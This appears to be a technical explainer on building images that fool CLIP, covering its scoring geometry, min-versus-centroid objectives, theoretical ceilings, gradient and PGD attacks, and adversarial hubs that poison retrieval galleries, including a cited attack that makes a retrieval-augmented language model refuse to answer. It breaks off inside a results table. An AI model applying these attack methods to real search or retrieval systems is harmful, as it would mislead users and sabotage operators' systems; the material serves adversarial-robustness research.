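# Finding images that fool CLIP, with and without access to the model's weights

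## How CLIP scores images and what counts as fooling it

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that measures how well a piece of text describes an image. OpenAI published it in 2021 along with its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and developers have since built it into image search, image classification and text-to-image generation. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, Kun and colleagues, 2023) reports that an optimiser can construct a single image that outscores each of ten famous paintings, including the *Mona Lisa* and *The Starry Night*, for the caption naming that painting. A person looking at the image sees none of the ten. The researchers made such images both with and without access to the model's weights.

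### From two encoders to one number

CLIP has two halves. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a caption into a list of the same length (512 numbers in the version called ViT-B/32). The usual name for such a list is an embedding, and it helps to picture it as an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions. A caption can be any text at all: a sentence, a search query, a class label, the title of a painting. The CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows,

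$$s(x,c)=\frac{g(x)\cdot f(c)}{\|g(x)\|\,\|f(c)\|},$$

where $g(x)$ is the embedding of image $x$ and $f(c)$ the embedding of caption $c$. A score of 1 means that the arrows point the same way, and a score near 0 that image and caption have nothing to do with each other.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both encoders from scratch on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs ($N$ was 32,768) and computes all $N \times N$ scores between its images and its captions. Only $N$ of these combinations are real. The objective rewards high scores for them and penalises high scores for the other $N^2-N$. For image number $i$ the loss is

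$$-\log\frac{\exp(s(x_i,c_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(s(x_i,c_j)/\tau)},$$

and a mirror-image term makes the images compete for each caption. The temperature $\tau$ is itself a learned number, which ended up at 1/100 in CLIP, as Liang, Zhang and colleagues note in *Mind the Gap* (2022).

This loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 0.2 to every score in the batch doesn't change it. A true pair doesn't need to reach any particular score, as long as it scores higher than the mismatched pairs. Because the scores are divided by $\tau$, a small lead is enough. In the test by Freiberger and colleagues, the *Mona Lisa* scores 0.32 with its own title and 0.19 with the runner-up, *Girl with a Pearl Earring*. Dividing that lead of 0.13 by $\tau$ gives 13, and $e^{13}$ is about 440,000, so the softmax (the step that turns scores into probabilities) gives the right title almost all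 of the probability.

A good match normally scores around 0.3, even though the scale goes up to 1. The ten paintings score between 0.27 and 0.33 for their own titles and between 0.03 and 0.20 for each other's. In *CLIPScore*, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) never observed a negative cosine and generally saw values from about 0 to about 0.4. Their metric, also called CLIPScore, multiplies the cosine by 2.5 so that scores span roughly 0 to 1, whereas the plain term "CLIP score" means the cosine itself.

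Absolute scores don't carry over between models either, so one can compare only the order of scores within a single model. *LAION-400M* (2021) discarded web images that scored below 0.3 against their captions, a threshold chosen by looking at examples. To select the best-scoring 30% of its pairs, another dataset project, DataComp, needed a cut-off of 0.281 with one version of CLIP and 0.243 with another, according to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024). A pair that scored 0.26 with both versions would fail the first cut-off but pass the second.

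Image embeddings and text embeddings also sit in separate regions of the shared space. Liang and colleagues named this separation the modality gap and measured a distance of 0.82 between the centres of the two sets of embeddings, which lie on a sphere where opposite points are 2 apart. Freiberger and colleagues attribute the fooling images they found to this gap.

Developers use the score in two directions. One is zero-shot classification, which compares a single image with several captions and needs no training examples for the classes. The software puts each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", embeds the resulting captions, and picks the one with the highest score. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way, matching an older network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples.

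Retrieval compares one caption with many images. The system stores an embedding for each image in its gallery, embeds the user's query, sorts the gallery by score and returns the top few, as Zhang, Suya and colleagues describe in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024).

What an attacker can achieve depends on whether CLIP is choosing a label for an image or an image for a query. A classifier gives each image a single label, so an image that scores 0.5 for a hundred captions still gets only one of them. In a search engine, the same image can rank first for all hundred queries.

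### What counts as fooling

The term "fooling image" comes from Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They worked with ordinary classifiers, including AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet. They evolved images by repeatedly making random mutations and keeping those that raised the classifier's confidence in some class. When they mutated pixels directly, AlexNet's median confidence over the 1,000 classes was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, though for 45 classes evolution had produced an unrecognisable image at 99% or more. When they instead evolved small networks that draw regular patterns, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations. They also used gradient ascent, starting near the average ImageNet picture and repeatedly adjusting all pixels slightly in the direction that raised one class's confidence, until it reached 99.99%.

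Their leading explanation was that a classifier has to divide up the whole space of possible images, including the enormous part that contains no photographs, so an image deep inside the "lion" region can be very far from any picture of a lion.

A fooling image is one that a model scores highly for a caption even though people see nothing in it that fits. Each of the images by Nguyen and colleagues does this for a single class. An image could hardly score highly for several classes at once with that kind of classifier, because the confidences over all classes sum to 100%. The idea of fooling a system about many targets at once comes from biometrics. *DeepMasterPrints* (Bontrager, Roy and colleagues, 2017) used an evolutionary search to produce synthetic fingerprints that match many different people. When the matcher was set to accept one false match in a thousand comparisons, the prints matched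 23% of the people in the dataset, and this rose to 77% when it was set to accept one in a hundred.

A fooling master image is the equivalent for captions. It scores highly for many different captions at once, though nothing in it fits them. Freiberger and colleagues named these images CLIPMasterPrints, after the fingerprints. Their strongest example scores 0.54 or 0.55 for each of the ten painting titles, while the best genuine painting scores 0.33.

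Three neighbouring terms are easy to confuse with these.

A small adversarial perturbation is a change to an existing photograph that people don't notice but that flips the model's answer. The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that does the most damage without moving any pixel value by more than a bound $\epsilon$. CLIP is extremely sensitive to such changes. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) reports that changing pixel values by at most one step on the scale from 0 to 255 cuts its accuracy on pet photographs from 87.4% to 1%. A perturbed dog photograph that scores highly for "library" is also a fooling image by the definition above, because its score doesn't match what people see. The term "perturbation" adds how somebody made the picture and how close it had to stay to the original.

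A typographic attack adds misleading text to the scene. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* shows the best-known example, in which CLIP labels an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note as an iPod.

An adversarial hub is an item that somebody has altered so that a retrieval system returns it for many unrelated queries. Hubs also occur naturally, because some points in high-dimensional spaces lie close to many others. In a gallery of 5,000 photographs, Zhang and colleagues found that the most frequent natural hub came first for 102 of 25,000 queries, while their adversarial hubs came first for about two orders of magnitude more. The usual measure is R@1, which for a hub is the share of queries that return it as the top result. An adversarial hub can be a sound clip as well as an image, and it may carry a message, such as an advertisement, or be noise that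 only spoils the results. A fooling master image becomes an adversarial hub only once somebody adds it to a gallery and it starts ranking first for queries there.

### Three hard cases

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) collected 1,162 real photographs of objects next to notes that name something else, such as a clock beside a sticky note that reads "taxi". Across 99 models, accuracy fell by 26 percentage points on average. It fell from 99.22% to 33.85% for one OpenAI version of CLIP, the same one on which Freiberger's group attacked the painting titles.

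Whether this counts as fooling CLIP depends on the caption. The high score is plainly wrong for "a photo of a taxi", but the word "taxi" is in the picture, and someone searching for signs that say "taxi" would want this photograph. The test also offers only two answers, the object and the written word, so it shows that the word outweighs the clock, but the embedding may still contain information about the clock. A person can read the note and see at once where the score came from, which is a good reason to treat typographic attacks separately.

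A picture of random static that scores highest for only the caption "lion" is a fooling image, but not a fooling master image. If the caption is instead "random noise image", the static is a correct match, and it scores a normal 0.28. In the same table of paintings, static scores 0.15 for the title of Klimt's *The Kiss*, and none of the nine paintings other than Klimt's scores above 0.14. If Klimt's painting is removed from the gallery, a search for its title returns the static. This doesn't count as fooling CLIP, because the static wins only because every remaining candidate is a poor match. A claim about fooling therefore needs genuine matches in the comparison, so Freiberger and colleagues measure their images against real pictures of each thing named.

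A collage that really shows ten objects is not a fooling image, because people see all ten and high scores for the ten captions are correct. Covering part of the picture also helps tell the two apart. Covering one tile of the collage should lower the score for that tile's caption and leave the other scores roughly unchanged. In a fooling master image, the signal for every caption is spread over the whole picture, which according to Freiberger and colleagues makes these images vulnerable to cropping and occlusion.

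The part of the definition that depends on human judgement has no sharp boundary. Some of the pictures by Nguyen and colleagues become half-recognisable once the viewer knows the label. The "starfish", for example, has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. The sensible standard is whether viewers would name the object without being told the label, and they would not name this one.

### What an attacker can compute

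The method for finding such images depends on how much the attacker knows about the model, which can range from everything to nothing.

1. **The weights.** This is white-box access, and everything below it is black-box. The attacker runs a private copy and can compute the gradient of the score, that is, how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. One backward pass through the network yields this for all pixels together. The situation is common, since CLIP's weights are public and many deployed systems run public models.

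2. **Embedding vectors.** Some services return the embedding of any image or text that a customer submits. The attacker embeds the captions once and can then compute every score at home, so a single query per candidate image covers ten captions or ten thousand. Gradients are out of practical reach. An image of 336 by 336 pixels in three colours consists of 338,688 numbers, and estimating one gradient by altering them singly would take that many queries and one more.

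3. **Scores.** The service returns a similarity for each pair of image and caption. The attacker can find the caption on which a candidate does worst and prefer candidates that improve it, which is all that a gradient-free search needs, but a hundred captions now cost a hundred numbers per candidate. These must be raw similarities. If the service returns softmax probabilities over ten labels, an image that scores 0.5 for all ten and an image that scores 0.1 for all ten both come back as ten times 10%, and the attacker can't tell a triumph from a failure.

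4. **The order of results.** The attacker sees only the top label or a ranking. By placing two images in the gallery one can learn which of them fits a query better, though not by how much, and not whether an image is further from winning on one query or on another. Most small improvements leave the order as it was and so give no signal. The name for this is decision-based access; vectors and scores together count as score-based access.

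5. **Nothing but a surrogate.** The attacker gets no output from the hidden model and attacks a different one with known weights, hoping that the image fools both. All the computations of the first rung are available, but on the wrong model. Nguyen and colleagues found early grounds for both hope and doubt: AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the images they had evolved against another network, GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet did so for 17.3% in the other direction. With 1,000 classes that is far above chance, and it still means that about four images in five failed.

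An attacker who has the model's weights may still have to guess what users will type. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish attackers who have a sample of real queries from those who have only captions from a public dataset.

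## The objective: one image that matches many captions

An optimiser improves a single number, so an attacker first has to turn "matches many captions" into a formula. Freiberger and colleagues start from captions $c_1,\dots,c_n$, each with a genuine matching image $x_k$ (ten titles and ten paintings, for example). The mined image $x$ succeeds if it outscores the genuine image for every caption:

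$$s(x,c_k) > s(x_k,c_k)\quad\text{for all } k.$$

The score a fooling image has to beat differs from caption to caption. *The Scream* scores 0.27 for its own title and *Las Meninas* 0.33, so an image that scores 0.30 for every caption outscores the first painting but not the second. A class label such as "lion" has many genuine photographs, and full success would mean outscoring all of them. For such labels, Freiberger and colleagues report the percentage of outperformed images (POI), which is the share of genuine images of the chosen classes that score lower than the fooling image for their own label.

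### The minimum

The success condition is awkward to optimise directly. Like a ranking, it gives no signal for most small improvements. Checking the condition also takes the genuine images, which an attacker may not have. Freiberger and colleagues therefore minimise a different quantity, by gradient descent or by evolutionary search:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\min_{k}\, s(x,c_k).$$

The loss depends only on the caption with the lowest score. If an image scores 0.40, 0.35 and 0.10 for three captions, its loss is −0.10, and raising the 0.40 to 0.60 doesn't change it. The optimiser has to raise the third score until it passes 0.35, at which point the second score is the lowest. The formula no longer includes the genuine images, but once the image's lowest score exceeds the highest genuine score (0.33 for the paintings), the success condition holds for all the captions.

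Freiberger and colleagues say they chose the minimum over a sum or an average to avoid poor local minima, in which the image matches a few captions extremely well and the rest badly, and no small step improves it. Some evidence that this works comes from a related problem, where one change has to fool a classifier on many images. *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) splits 10,000 small test pictures into groups and searches for one perturbation per group. Optimising for the picture on which the attack did worst succeeded on "hard" pictures where averaging failed, so it fooled the classifier on every picture in more of the groups.

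### The average and the centroid

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FoCLIP*, build on the work on CLIPMasterPrints but maximise the average score over the captions. Zhang and colleagues average the caption embeddings first and then maximise the cosine between the image and this average, the centroid. The two objectives have the same solution. Write $u$ for the image embedding and $t_k$ for the caption embeddings, all scaled to length 1, and $m=\frac1n\sum_k t_k$ for the centroid. Then

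$$\frac1n\sum_{k} u\cdot t_k \;=\; u\cdot m \;=\; \|m\|\cos(u,m).$$

The length $\|m\|$ depends only on the captions, so the image with the highest cosine with the centroid also has the highest average score. Chen and colleagues' rewriting of their loss confirms this. Zhang and colleagues count it as an advantage that they don't have to optimise against each query separately. The saving is small if the caption embeddings are already stored, because a hundred dot products take almost no compute compared with one pass through the image encoder.

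In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) also derive the centroid objective, for text passages planted in a text search engine. They start with the attacker's goal, which is to get the planted passage into the top $k$ results for as many queries as possible. For each query, the planted passage must be more similar to the query than the passage currently in $k$-th place. An attacker who can't read the collection doesn't know these thresholds, so Ben-Tov and Sharif drop them and maximise the sum of the planted passage's similarities to the queries, which is equivalent to the centroid objective.

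Without the thresholds, a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 on a query already won counts as much as a rise from 0.25 to 0.35 that wins a new one. The substitute still worked well in their tests. As a passage moved closer to the centroid of the known queries, it also appeared in the top ten for more of the held-out queries.

### The ceiling

The formula for the average also limits how well any single image can do. A minimum is never larger than an average, and a cosine is never larger than 1, so

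$$\min_k s(x,c_k)\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_k s(x,c_k)\;\le\;\|m\|.$$

To find $\|m\|$, multiply the centroid by itself. This gives $n^2$ products of caption embeddings, divided by $n^2$. The $n$ products of a caption with itself equal 1. The other $n(n-1)$ have some average $r$, the average similarity between two different captions. Hence

$$\|m\|=\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\,r}{n}}.$$

| Average similarity between captions | 3 captions | 10 captions | 25 captions | 100 captions | no limit on number |
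|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| r = 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| r = 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

As the number of captions grows, the ceiling falls towards zero if they have nothing in common, but levels off at $\sqrt{r}$ if they are even modestly similar. Averaging cancels what is unique to each caption and leaves the component they share, which an image can align with however many captions there are.

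One image can beat the genuine match for every caption because captions resemble each other somewhat and genuine matches score only about 0.3, which is related to the modality gap. If $r$ is above 0.09, the ceiling on the image's average score stays above 0.3 for any number of captions. If genuine matches scored 0.8 and $r$ were 0.2, no image could beat them on even two captions, because the ceiling for two is 0.77.

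Zhang and colleagues' measurements roughly agree with the formula. They used ImageBind, a model related to CLIP that embeds images, text, sound and three other kinds of data in one space. Their texts, captions from the MS COCO photograph collection, have an average similarity of 0.219 with one another, so the formula predicts an average similarity of $\sqrt{0.219}=0.468$ between the centre of all the texts and the individual queries. They report 0.454. The small difference may arise because the two averages come from different samples.

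The optimised image has an average cosine similarity of 0.392 with the queries, compared with 0.311 for the true image-caption pairs, so a typical query matches it better than the photograph the query describes. Dividing 0.392 by 0.454, the length of the mean text embedding, gives a cosine of about 0.86 with the text centre. A random image averages only 0.014 with the texts, which gives a cosine of about 0.03, so the optimisation started from an image nearly at right angles to the centre.

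Captions in CLIP can be more similar to each other than this. The strongest image by Freiberger and colleagues has an average similarity of 0.54 to the ten painting titles, slightly above the table's maximum of 0.53 for $r=0.2$. Solving the formula for $r$ shows that the average similarity between the titles must be at least about 0.22. With the same version of CLIP, one of the images by Chen and colleagues averages nearly 0.66 over titles of famous artworks, which requires an average similarity between those titles of at least 0.37. Such similarity is plausible, since each caption used by Freiberger and colleagues consists of a title in quotation marks, the word "by" and a painter's name.

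*The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (Levi and Gilboa, 2024) found that, in a smaller version of CLIP, the text embeddings of MS COCO captions form a shell whose centre is 1.03 times the shell's typical radius from the origin. If the embeddings all have roughly the same length, this implies an $r$ of about 0.51 and a ceiling of about 0.72.

Ben-Tov and Sharif saw a matching pattern across text search models. Models in which random texts have high similarity tended to be easier to attack, and more varied sets of queries were harder to cover. The researchers leave open whether the geometry is the cause. Reaching a high similarity helps the attacker only if it is high compared with the scores of genuine results, and in a text-only space a crowded geometry can raise those scores too.

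### Aiming at a sample of captions

An attacker with only a sample of $n$ queries can compute only that sample's centroid, $m$. An embedding placed there has an average similarity of $\|m\|$ to the sampled queries but only $r/\|m\|$ to new ones, provided the new queries resemble the sample as much as its members resemble one another. With $r=0.219$, the average similarity to new queries is 0.40 for a sample of 10 and 0.46 for a sample of 100, and it approaches 0.47 as the sample grows. In practice, Zhang and colleagues found that enlarging the sample beyond about 100 queries brought only marginal gains.

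Aiming at a typical caption works much worse than aiming at the centroid. When Zhang and colleagues used the medoid, the most central of the actual query embeddings, their hubs ranked first for 11.8% of queries, compared with 85.1% for the centroid. This is because a caption's average similarity to all the others is $\|m\|$ times its cosine with the centroid. For a typical ImageBind caption this average is about 0.2, so even an image aligned perfectly with that caption would on average score below the 0.311 of the true pairs. Other averages, such as the geometric median (85.3%) or a centroid without outliers (84.0%), performed about as well as the centroid.

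### Where the minimum and the average part

For example, two identical captions might have the embedding $(1,0)$ and an unrelated third caption the embedding $(0,1)$. The centroid is $(\tfrac23,\tfrac13)$, and an image pointing that way scores 0.89, 0.89 and 0.45. The image that maximizes the lowest score points along the diagonal and scores 0.71 for each caption. This reduces the average slightly, from 0.75 to 0.71, but raises the lowest score from 0.45 to 0.71.

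Which image is more useful depends on how high the genuine images score. If they score 0.6, the diagonal image beats all three and the centroid image beats two. If they score 0.8, the centroid image still beats two and the diagonal image beats none. Maximizing the minimum score therefore suits the all-or-nothing condition that Freiberger and colleagues set, while maximizing the average suits a spammer who wants to win as many queries as possible and accepts losing some.

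Zhang and colleagues calculate how a hypothetical hub lying exactly at the centroid would perform and treat the result as an upper bound on both average similarity and R@1. It is an upper bound on average similarity, but it can't be a general bound on R@1, because in the example with genuine scores of 0.6, the diagonal image ranks first for more captions than the centroid does. Ben-Tov and Sharif run a similar simulation, which they call the "perfect" attack, and acknowledge that a real attack may do better.

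Optimizing the average score leaves unusual captions with the lowest scores. An image at the centroid would score, for each caption, the cosine between that caption and the centroid. Levi and Gilboa found that this cosine correlates almost perfectly with a caption's average similarity to the others (0.9998 on MS COCO) and is lower for more exotic captions. Chen and colleagues address this by penalizing the variance of the scores. In the two-dimensional example, this penalty moves the solution from the centroid towards the diagonal. Lowering the high scores towards the low ones also reduces the penalty, so its weight needs to be chosen carefully.

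For the minimum, the length of the centroid is often a loose ceiling. The argument for the average works equally well for a weighted average: for any weights $w_k\ge 0$ that sum to 1,

$$\min_k u\cdot t_k\;\le\;\sum_k w_k\,(u\cdot t_k)\;\le\;\Big\|\sum_k w_k t_k\Big\|.$$

The tightest ceiling comes from the weights that make the blend of captions as short as possible. In the example these are ¼, ¼ and ½, which give $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, with a length of 0.71. The diagonal vector reaches this ceiling. In any number of dimensions, a vector pointing along the shortest blend also reaches the ceiling. It scores at least the blend's length for every caption, because if a caption scored lower, giving that caption more weight would shorten the blend further. A single outlying caption can lower this ceiling even when it hardly changes $r$.

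That may help to explain the results for long lists. Freiberger and colleagues mined ten images for each of eight list sizes, from 25 to 1,000 ImageNet classes. Scores declined as the lists grew, but even the images aimed at all 1,000 classes scored as well as or better than most genuine photographs. With $r=0.2$, the ceiling on the average falls only from 0.48 to 0.45 over that range. The ceiling on the minimum can fall further, because adding a class may shorten the shortest blend and cannot lengthen it. The search also gets harder, because every run had 1,000 steps and each step works only on the worst-scoring caption.

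### Embeddings are not yet images

These ceilings all show that a vector with high scores for many captions exists, but they don't prove that the image encoder produces that vector for any image. The "perfect" attack by Ben-Tov and Sharif has the same limitation, since they compute the ideal vector but never turn it into text.

We can only find out how close real images come to the ceiling by searching for them. In the ImageBind image that reached 0.392, every pixel had to stay within 16 steps (out of 255) of its value in an ordinary photograph. When Zhang and colleagues raised this limit to 64, R@1 rose from 85.1% to 91.5%, so the limit probably explains at least part of the gap to the ceiling.

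## Gradient descent when the weights are known

Freiberger and colleagues raise the lowest score in two ways, both using gradients computed with the model's weights. Unrestricted descent starts from random pixels and lets them take any value. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a photograph and keeps every pixel near its original value.

### Unrestricted descent

The attacker first runs the text encoder over all the captions and stores the embeddings. Each step then goes like this:

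1. The image encoder turns the current image $x$ into an embedding, and one dot product per caption gives all the scores.
2. The program picks out the caption with the lowest score, $c_{\min}$.
3. A backward pass through the image encoder computes the gradient $\nabla_x s(x,c_{\min})$, with one number for each colour value of each pixel.
4. The program changes all the values at once, $x^{t+1}=x^t+\eta\,\nabla_x s(x^t,c_{\min})$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the move.

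Ignoring the other captions is correct as long as one caption has the lowest score, because a tiny change to the image can't alter which caption that is. The gradient of the minimum is then the gradient of that caption's score. Where two captions tie for the lowest score, the minimum has no single gradient. Either caption's gradient, or any weighted average of the two, is then a subgradient, and the program uses one of them.

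Descent keeps running into these creases. Suppose that two captions score 0.20 and 0.21, and that a step for either one raises its own score by 0.03 and lowers the other's by 0.01. A step for the first caption changes the scores to 0.23 and 0.20. The second caption now has the lower score, and a step for it changes them to 0.22 and 0.23. Both captions have gained 0.02 in two steps, although the lowest score didn't change in the first. The steps keep alternating until a step lowers one caption's score as much as it raises the other's.

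With many captions, the hard ones get most of the steps and the easy ones may get none. Each caption's share of the steps corresponds to its weight $w_k$ in the tightest upper bound on the minimum. In the earlier example with two identical captions and an unrelated third, the unrelated caption would get about half of the steps.

Freiberger and colleagues ran 1,000 such steps from a random image, using the optimiser Adam at a learning rate of 0.1. Adam replaces the gradient in each update with a running average that gives the newest gradient a weight of 10%, and divides each value's move by the typical size of its recent gradients. The averaging probably helps because it blends the gradients of whichever captions were worst over the last ten steps or so, which dampens the see-saw. The researchers call the method stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but every step scores all the captions, so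 only the starting image is random.

The result looks like noise, and it is the image that scored 0.54 or 0.55 for each of the ten painting titles.

### Staying close to a photograph

PGD minimises the same loss $\mathcal{L}$, the negative of the lowest score, but changes the update:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla\mathcal{L}(x^t))\big).$$

The sign keeps only the direction of each gradient, so every colour value moves by the same amount $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then clips any value that differs from the original photograph by more than $\epsilon$. Freiberger and colleagues used $\alpha=1$ and $\epsilon=15$ on the scale from 0 to 255, again for 1,000 steps.

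If a pixel's red value is 120 in the photograph, it may range from 105 to 135. When the gradient of the loss with respect to that value is negative, more red lowers the loss, so the value rises to 121, regardless of the gradient's size. Fifteen steps in the same direction bring it to 135. A sixteenth would make it 136, but clipping returns it to 135, where it stays until the gradient's sign changes, perhaps because a different caption has become the worst. The value then drops to 134. A value that starts at 250 can rise by only 5, because the maximum is 255.

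Using only the sign of the gradient makes sense under this kind of limit. For a small change to the image, the score rises by roughly the sum of each value's gradient times its change. If no value may change by more than $\epsilon$, this sum is largest when every value moves the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the score, and it then equals $\epsilon$ times the total of the absolute gradients. A 336-by-336 image has 338,688 colour values, so if changing a single value by one step improved the score by only a millionth on average, changing them all by one step would improve it by about 0.34, which is more than a genuine painting scores for its own title. The gradients change as the image changes, so PGD takes many small steps and recomputes the gradients each time.

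*Bridging the Task Gap* (2025) describes the usual form of PGD, which adds the sign of the gradient because the attacker wants to increase a classifier's error. This form can also start at a random point within the bound, whereas Freiberger's group started at the photograph itself.

Sign steps don't get smaller as the image improves. Even in the last step, each value that changes moves by 1, so the image can easily overshoot. Freiberger's group therefore kept the image with the lowest loss when they mined images for up to 1,000 ImageNet classes.

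A person can still recognise the photograph in the finished image but can also see unnatural patterns over it. Freiberger and colleagues report poor results with a bound of 10 or less but give no scores. They take this as a sign that a fooling master image must lie far from natural images.

### One image for 25,000 captions

For their adversarial hubs, Zhang and colleagues also used 1,000 steps of PGD with a bound of 16. They computed the centroid of 100 random MS COCO captions and altered a randomly chosen photograph to move its embedding towards that centroid. Because the centroid stays fixed, the optimisation doesn't have to look for the worst caption or swing back and forth between captions. They then added the altered photograph to the gallery and ran all 25,000 captions as queries, of which the attacker had known 0.4%. They built 100 hubs for each model.

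With ImageBind, this produced the hubs that came first for 85.1% of queries on average. In the researchers' direct comparison with natural hubs, theirs came first 21,136 times, and the best natural hub came first 102 times. Results differed for three other models. Two were versions of OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, one with a ViT image encoder (a transformer) and one with a ResNet-50 encoder (an older type of network). The third was AudioCLIP, which extends CLIP to sound.

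| Model attacked | Right photo first, no hub | Right photo first, hub added | Hub first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 48.4% | 10.9% | 85.1% |
| OpenCLIP, ViT | 48.5% | 11.3% | 84.4% |
| OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 | 28.3% | 1.4% | 97.6% |
| AudioCLIP | 18.8% | 8.8% | 62.0% |

A single hub can take only one place in each list of results. With ImageBind, the right photograph was still among the first ten results for 79.8% of queries, down from 81.0%. The damage is severe for a system that shows or uses only the top result, but slight for a person who looks through a page of results.

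Hubs don't consistently do best where the model is worst at finding the right photograph, even though the competition is weaker there. The ResNet-50 row fits that pattern, but the AudioCLIP row doesn't. Results on AudioCLIP also varied a lot from hub to hub, with a standard deviation of 18.7 percentage points compared with 3.1 for ImageBind. ResNets aren't always the easiest target either. Freiberger and colleagues found that a much larger ResNet version of CLIP resisted their PGD images somewhat better than the transformer version did.

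The method also works on sound. In a gallery of 816 audio clips, an altered clip was ImageBind's top result for 52.2% of text queries.

### Borrowed captions and narrower targets

Because a sample of real queries may be hard to get, Zhang and colleagues also built hubs from the texts of other datasets and tested them on the MS COCO captions. Captions of video clips (MSR-VTT) worked best, with the hub ranking first for 35.8% of queries and in the top ten for 76.8%. Captions of sounds (AudioCaps) gave 10.6%, and texts from a collection of bird photographs (CUB-200) gave 4.8%.

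This is a steep fall from 85.1%. The researchers say that the attack "remains effective", which is fair for the video captions but an exaggeration for the birds if the aim is to take over a search engine. Still, 4.8% of 25,000 queries is 1,200, more than ten times as many as the most frequent natural hub gets.

A spammer may prefer to appear only in searches on one subject, which also makes the image harder to notice. The same procedure does this if the centroid comes from captions on that subject. Zhang's group defined subjects in two ways:

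- **By cluster.** They sorted the 25,000 captions into 1,000 groups of similar embeddings. A hub aimed at one group came first for 100% of that group's captions and for 8.6% of the full set of queries.
- **By word.** They took 100 words for visible things and aimed each hub at all the captions containing one of them. Such a hub came first for only 28.6% of those captions, and for 0.2% of the full set.

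The researchers attribute the gap between 100% and 28.6% to captions within a cluster being closer in meaning. In terms of the ceiling, these captions have a high average similarity $r$, and so a long centroid. But that doesn't explain why the word hubs do so much worse than a general hub. A general hub wins 85.1% of all captions, so it presumably wins well over 28.6% of those containing a typical word, and a hub aimed at the centroid of a word's own captions should do at least as well on them.

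Hubs built from the AudioCaps or MSR-VTT captions containing a word ranked first for 58.9% and 67.1%, respectively, of the MS COCO captions containing that word. These rates are about twice the 28.6% for hubs built from the MS COCO captions themselves, which makes the lower figure look even stranger. The two experiments used different words, though, because this one included any word that both datasets shared. If these included very common words, the hubs would have been close to general ones. Either way, 28.6% is a doubtful measure of how well an attacker can target a word.

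Borrowed captions worked even better with clusters. Hubs built with the bird texts ranked first for 71.6% of the MS COCO captions in their cluster, compared with 96.7% for AudioCaps and 91.1% for MSR-VTT. These results slightly overstate what an attacker could achieve, because the researchers clustered the borrowed and MS COCO captions together, which an attacker without the real queries couldn't do. They then tested each hub on the MS COCO captions in its cluster, which were therefore close to the borrowed ones.

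Freiberger and colleagues saw a similar spread with their own objective. They used PGD to optimize images for half of the terms that a lexical database lists under a noun such as "dog" or "musical instrument". The images usually scored only slightly lower on the other half, and sometimes just as high.

### Why a bound of 8 can work when 10 is too small

When Zhang and colleagues halved their bound to 8, the hub still ranked first for 62.8% of queries and in the top ten for 96.4%. Freiberger's group got poor results with a bound of 10. They described their bound of 15 as larger than usual, while Zhang's group called 16 a common choice.

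Much of the disagreement probably comes from different definitions of success. A hub that ranks first for 62.8% of queries would still fail the all-or-nothing condition that Freiberger's group set. The genuine matches also differ. Even without a hub, ImageBind ranks the right photograph first for fewer than half of the MS COCO captions, presumably in part because many captions describe everyday scenes that fit several photographs. Freiberger's group chose famous paintings because CLIP is unlikely to confuse them.

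The objectives widen this difference. Under a tight bound the image can't change much, and maximising the minimum uses up that limited change on the captions that are hardest to match. Optimising for the centroid instead leaves those captions unmatched and matches the easy ones.

The step size may also matter. With steps of 1 and a bound of 10, each colour value has only 21 possible settings, and most keep switching between adjacent ones as the worst caption changes. Smaller steps might have found a better image within the same bound.

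The model also differed, ImageBind in one case and OpenAI's CLIP in the other. Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025) provide a partial test in *One Pic is All it Takes*. They attacked systems in which a language model answers questions using retrieved images of document pages. One of the retrieval models was the large OpenAI version of CLIP that Freiberger's group had used for ImageNet. Starting from an irrelevant page, they ran 250 PGD steps with a bound of 8, maximising the summed similarity to a set of queries while also making the language model refuse to answer. The page was the top result for 90% to 98% of held-out queries, depending on which language model they attacked alongside CLIP.

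So OpenAI's CLIP doesn't by itself require a bound above 10. But the test was easy, because CLIP found a correct page for only 21% of these queries before the attack, and there were only 20 held-back queries, all about artificial intelligence and so presumably similar. The update formula that Shereen and colleagues print limits each step rather than the total change. This is probably a mistake, since they give 8 as the maximum change to the image, but if their code did the same, the real changes could have exceeded 8.

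The choice of model does matter in other cases. The same attack never ranked the page first against two newer retrieval models, ColPali and GME.

None of these experiments varies one factor at a time. To separate the factors' effects, researchers would have to keep the model and captions the same, test both objectives at several bounds, and report the lowest score as well as the share of captions won.

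### A single caption needs far less

Matching one caption takes a much smaller change than matching many. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, an earlier work by some of the researchers behind the adversarial hubs, took 100 ImageNet photographs, gave each the label of a different, randomly chosen image, and ran 7,500 PGD steps to raise the cosine with that label. They call the altered photographs illusions. These are the results for ImageBind:

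| Largest change to any pixel value | Average cosine with the false label | Share classified as the false label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original photograph) | 0.09 | 0% |
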